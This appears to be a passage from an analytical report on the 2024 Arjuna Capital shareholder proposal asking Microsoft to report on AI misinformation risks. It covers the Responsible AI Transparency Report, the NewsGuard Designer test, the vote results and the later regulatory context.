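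The independent estimates are therefore the fairer comparison, and Arjuna's Microsoft campaign does poorly on them, since support was apparently more than twice as high at the other two companies. But the circumstances also differed. Open MIC reported that Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), another large proxy adviser, supported the Meta proposal. The Alphabet vote came shortly after what Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*, called "massive blowback" over Google's new AI search features.

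The request had also become slightly easier to meet. The filers had asked Microsoft to report on the effectiveness of its efforts, but they asked Meta how it "will measure" effectiveness. Meta could answer that by describing a method without publishing any results.

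## The 2024 refiling and the test of the board's promise

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, just inside the deadline the board had given shareholders. In July, Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and Ekō refiled their proposal because they thought the new report didn't meet their request. Shareholders voting in December could compare the report with what the board had promised.

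### What the Transparency Report covered

The board had promised "key information" on how Microsoft mitigated the risks of false information, and the report has a section on this. According to the summary in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), the section describes product features meant to protect "information integrity", some of their limitations, and the industry standards and partnerships that Microsoft supports. The board had also promised to cover the partnership with OpenAI, but its summary doesn't mention OpenAI.

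Arjuna's resolution is a harder test. Like the earlier reports, this one is strongest on the steps Microsoft was taking. On public welfare, Microsoft discusses the dangers to elections and democracy and admits that AI-made content is becoming harder to trace. But Open MIC complained that the report didn't indicate how severe the harms might be or how often they occurred, for either the public or Microsoft. The report therefore leaves largely unanswered the first two parts of the resolution, which asked for an assessment of the risks.

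Unlike the earlier documents, the report includes a test result on effectiveness. NewsGuard, whose work the filers had cited in 2023, tested Microsoft Designer, an image-generating app, and got harmful content in 12 percent of its test scenarios. After Microsoft adjusted the app's safety settings, the figure fell to 3.6 percent.

In the proxy statement, the board subtracted these failure rates from 100 percent and said the safeguards were at first "88% effective at preventing problematic content" and later 96 percent effective. The subtraction is right, but the results measure effectiveness only if every test would have produced a bad image without safeguards. If only 60 percent would have, the original safeguards stopped 48 of every 60 bad images, or 80 percent, and the improved ones stopped 94 percent. Nobody can calculate effectiveness in the board's sense without testing Designer with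 its safeguards off. The safer claim is that Microsoft's changes cut the failure rate by 70 percent.

That is still a good result, and it came from an outside tester. But it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get misleading images, because people trying to make a system fail choose different prompts. The board also didn't say how many prompts NewsGuard used, or whether it used the same ones in both rounds. If it did, the second score could partly reflect fixes for those prompts.

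The larger limitation is that Designer makes pictures, while much of the filers' evidence was about chatbots giving false answers in text. According to Glass Lewis, NewsGuard also reported in June 2024 that ten chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had repeated Russian disinformation 32 percent of the time. The test used 57 prompts based on 19 false stories. The 32 percent is an average, so Copilot may have done better or worse, and the test isn't comparable to the one of Designer. Even so, a shareholder who had read only the board's 96 percent figure would have had an optimistic view of Microsoft's AI tools.

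### Open MIC's verdict

Open MIC liked the Designer case because it had a measurable result, an outside tester and a clear response from Microsoft to a bad score. Open MIC said the report would be far more useful if more of it followed that pattern. It also credited Microsoft with explaining its approach to AI more fully than before.

Open MIC's main criticism was that Microsoft described problems and procedures but left out the data. In the report, Microsoft explains how it maps, measures and manages "jailbreaks", in which users get around a system's safeguards. Open MIC reasoned that a company that regularly does this work must have some figures on how often jailbreaks happen. Microsoft also says that employees flagged more than 300 potentially damaging uses of its products in 2023, but not how many of these concerns management upheld. The report counts 30 responsible AI tools but, according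 to Open MIC, does not explain what they do or who uses them.

The point about jailbreaks is convincing, since Microsoft had already said in 2023 that it measured them. Open MIC was less convincing when it suggested that Microsoft might encourage misuse by outlining its methods for finding jailbreaks. A general outline gives an attacker little help, and it is odd for a group that wants more disclosure to object to this one.

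Open MIC wanted Microsoft to publish the same measurements regularly, in a structured format, so that outsiders could compare one year with the next, which a single before-and-after test doesn't allow.

Open MIC also pointed out that the report came after the 21 percent vote, though it acknowledged that Microsoft didn't present it as a response. The vote can't be the reason the report exists, because Microsoft had promised it five months earlier. The vote could have influenced the report's contents, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

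### A stronger case for the same request

The filers didn't change the resolution, but they rewrote much of the argument for it. They dropped the complaint about the Ethics and Society team and the phrase "Microsoft's ChatGPT", and relied more on examples from Microsoft's own products. The proposal now included the Washington Post's finding about Bing, which had appeared only in Arjuna's letter the year before. The filers also mentioned Copilot answers that users had called "bizarre, disturbing, and in some cases, harmful", and a campaign chatbot that spread conspiracy theories.

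The filers' most useful new example concerned elections. Microsoft had limited its chatbot's answers to election questions in English, but the filers cited a follow-up report by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, that found partly or completely wrong answers in other languages. In an earlier study, described by Glass Lewis, the group had put 400 questions about elections in ten EU countries to four chatbots, in ten languages. It found none of them reliable, including Copilot, though Google's Gemini did worst. A shareholder who read an accurate description of the English safeguard would learn nothing about the answers given to voters who asked in Polish or Portuguese.

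Some of the new material was weaker. The filers said Microsoft had already faced "substantial defamation litigation" over its AI, but they cited only an August 2023 newspaper article as support. They also reported that Eurasia Group ranked generative AI fourth among the world's political risks, without mentioning that the group had ranked it third a year earlier.

The proponents addressed the Transparency Report in one sentence, saying that it didn't address "many of these critical questions". They had only 500 words and couldn't say much more, but the board was about to rely on that report.

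### The board's second answer

In 2023 the board had called another report unnecessary. In 2024 it called the report "duplicative of existing reporting and unnecessary", with a better basis because the Transparency Report now existed. The board also described Microsoft's program as "multi-faceted" instead of "longstanding and effective". It now claimed that Microsoft reported extensively on its practices and "their effectiveness", which addressed Arjuna's request more directly than anything in the 2023 statement.

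The Designer figures were the only results the board quoted to support it. For other numbers, the board referred shareholders to Microsoft's reports under the EU code, which mostly count Microsoft's actions.

Microsoft dropped the staffing figures, since the filers no longer raised the subject, and added three points. One was the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, which the company had created since buying Miburo. Its analysts track influence campaigns by foreign governments and had published reports on the war in Ukraine and on threats to elections and the 2024 Olympics.

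Another was a set of four Information Integrity Principles for products such as Bing, LinkedIn and Xbox. Microsoft promises in one to respect freedom of expression, and in the other three to counter foreign influence operations with authoritative content, not to profit willfully from them, and not to let its products amplify them. None of the four deals with a chatbot's own errors.

The last was the elections accord, a voluntary agreement that Microsoft and 19 other technology companies announced in February 2024. They promised to work against deceptive AI content, for instance by improving deepfake detection. The accord was directly relevant to the proposal, which warned about elections, but it too targeted deliberate deception.

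### The reply and the advice to investors

Arjuna Capital and Open MIC published their reply on October 30, a day after Microsoft began mailing the proxy statement. All five incidents in its list of Microsoft's failures involve the company's technology, a clear improvement on the 2023 letter:

- Copilot repeated a false claim that CNN would broadcast a presidential debate with a delay of one or two minutes.
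- Image Creator produced fake photographs of people tampering with ballots.
- In one study, only 54 percent of Copilot's answers to medical questions were scientifically accurate.
- A chatbot for New York City entrepreneurs suggested that they could take workers' tips.
- Copilot cited debunked research on race and intelligence.

The letter calls the New York system "Microsoft's MyCity Chatbot", but it was the city's chatbot, built with Microsoft's technology. The debate example is stronger evidence because the error was avoidable. According to Glass Lewis, Meta's chatbot and X's Grok answered the same question correctly.

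The letter gave the board much the same answer as the year before. It listed the Transparency Report among the documents that "simply outline the Company's commitments", though it acknowledged that this one went deeper. The filers wanted to know how Microsoft's principles and frameworks "are actually working".

The letter never mentions the NewsGuard test. This was a mistake, because the test was the board's best evidence and contradicted the claim that Microsoft had only outlined its commitments. Open MIC had already publicly praised the test. The filers could have used it to argue that Microsoft was able to publish such results and should do so for Copilot.

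Glass Lewis, which had spoken to Microsoft on October 8 and to a shareholder proponent two days later, recommended a vote for the proposal. It explained briefly that information about Microsoft's exposure to these risks "could be decision-useful for shareholders". This reason is narrower than the one the filers gave, because it concerns what investors need to know about the company and doesn't depend on any judgment of Microsoft's safeguards.

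### The vote of December 10, 2024

The proposal lost again, with support falling from 21.16 percent in 2023 to 18.67 percent. Microsoft's certified count was 956,598,432 votes for and 4,167,583,544 against, with 74,910,338 abstentions.

Two other proposals were on the ballot in both years, and the votes on them give some idea of whether shareholders had turned against critical reports in general.

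| Subject of the proposal | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 33.57% | 32.03% |
| AI misinformation and disinformation | 21.16% | 18.67% |
| Risks of weapons development | 15.19% | 15.26% |

Support for Arjuna's proposal fell the most, but three proposals are too few to show much. The vote count doesn't record shareholders' reasons, so any explanation of the fall is conjecture. Some shareholders may have read the Transparency Report and decided it was enough, as the board would have hoped. A single investor could also explain the change. The proposal got about 118 million fewer votes than in 2023, and Glass Lewis listed seven shareholders that each held more shares than that, though there is no sign that any of them switched sides.

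A new proposal on AI data sourcing unexpectedly won 36.19 percent, the most of any shareholder proposal that day. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative nonprofit, filed it, asking how Microsoft dealt with the risks of using other people's data improperly to train AI. NLPC's request closely followed the structure of Arjuna's and listed the same risks to operations, finances and public welfare. At least 847 million shares must have been voted for NLPC's proposal but not for Arjuna's.

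So a large group of investors was willing to ask Microsoft for a report on AI risk, but not for this one. Glass Lewis had recommended both proposals, so its advice can't explain the gap. The data proposal may have won more support because the financial risk was more obvious, since The New York Times and other publishers were already suing Microsoft over copyright. Another possible reason is that the board had less to show on data. It cited model fact sheets, blog posts and a summary of training data that EU law would require from 2025, whereas on misinformation it had a published report with a section on the subject. A third is that NLPC asked only how Microsoft "measures the effectiveness" of its efforts, the same easier wording that Arjuna's group had used at Meta. These are guesses too, but if the second is right, the Transparency Report helped the board somewhat.

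### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The misinformation proposal does not appear to have returned to the ballot in 2025 or 2026. Its earlier support was high enough that Microsoft could not have excluded it for weak support. Under Rule 14a-8, a company could exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one that shareholders had voted on in the previous five years, if the latest vote was within three years and fell below a resubmission threshold. The threshold was 5 percent after one vote, 15 percent after two, and 25 percent after three or more. Arjuna's proposal cleared the first two thresholds, with 21.16 percent in the first vote and 18.67 percent in the second. A third vote at that level would have let Microsoft exclude a fourth attempt.

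That may have made another campaign look less worthwhile, but the filers' reason is unclear. In August 2025, Microsoft asked the SEC to support its exclusion of two proposals, according to Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC*. One was investor John Chevedden's request for an independent board chair, which Microsoft excluded without waiting for the SEC's answer. There is no evidence that the other was Arjuna's.

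A lawsuit by ExxonMobil is another possible explanation, though a weak one. In January 2024 the oil company sued Arjuna and the Dutch group Follow This to keep their climate proposal off its ballot. Both withdrew it, and in June a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case against Arjuna after it promised not to file such proposals at Exxon again. The suit showed that a filer could be sued over a nonbinding request. But it hadn't deterred Arjuna, which refiled at Microsoft only weeks after the case ended.

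One of the AI proposals on the 2025 ballot asked Microsoft to report on the risk that its generative AI was biased against religious or political views, and it won 0.69 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Its backers feared that Microsoft would suppress legitimate opinion, which was nearly the opposite of the Arjuna supporters' fear that it would let through too much falsehood. An assessment with published error rates could have been useful to both groups, since a filter can make either mistake.

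Microsoft continued its EU reports and published a second Transparency Report in June 2025. The board had said in 2024 that Microsoft was considering investors' suggestions as it developed the Transparency Report.

The legal basis for proposals like Arjuna's is now in doubt. In its September 16, 2026 plan to rescind Rule 14a-8, the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would also make it easier for a company to vote proxies at its discretion on proposals that shareholders raise at a meeting but that are not in the proxy statement. Shareholders who gave their proxies could opt out. A filer in Arjuna's position could then lose both its space in the proxy statement and some of the votes it might have won at the meeting.

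Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does. The pledge came from a settlement with NLPC, which had filed a proposal on the subject, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The pledge appears to leave time for one more round of proposals after this year's.

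One proposal for Microsoft's December 8, 2026 meeting asks for a report on whether the company's human rights checks effectively detect customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. It won more than 26 percent of the vote in 2025, and its filers now hold over $300 million in Microsoft stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The group says Microsoft at first failed to find that the Israeli military was misusing its technology, and confirmed only after journalists reported misuse that the military had stored mass surveillance data on its cloud.
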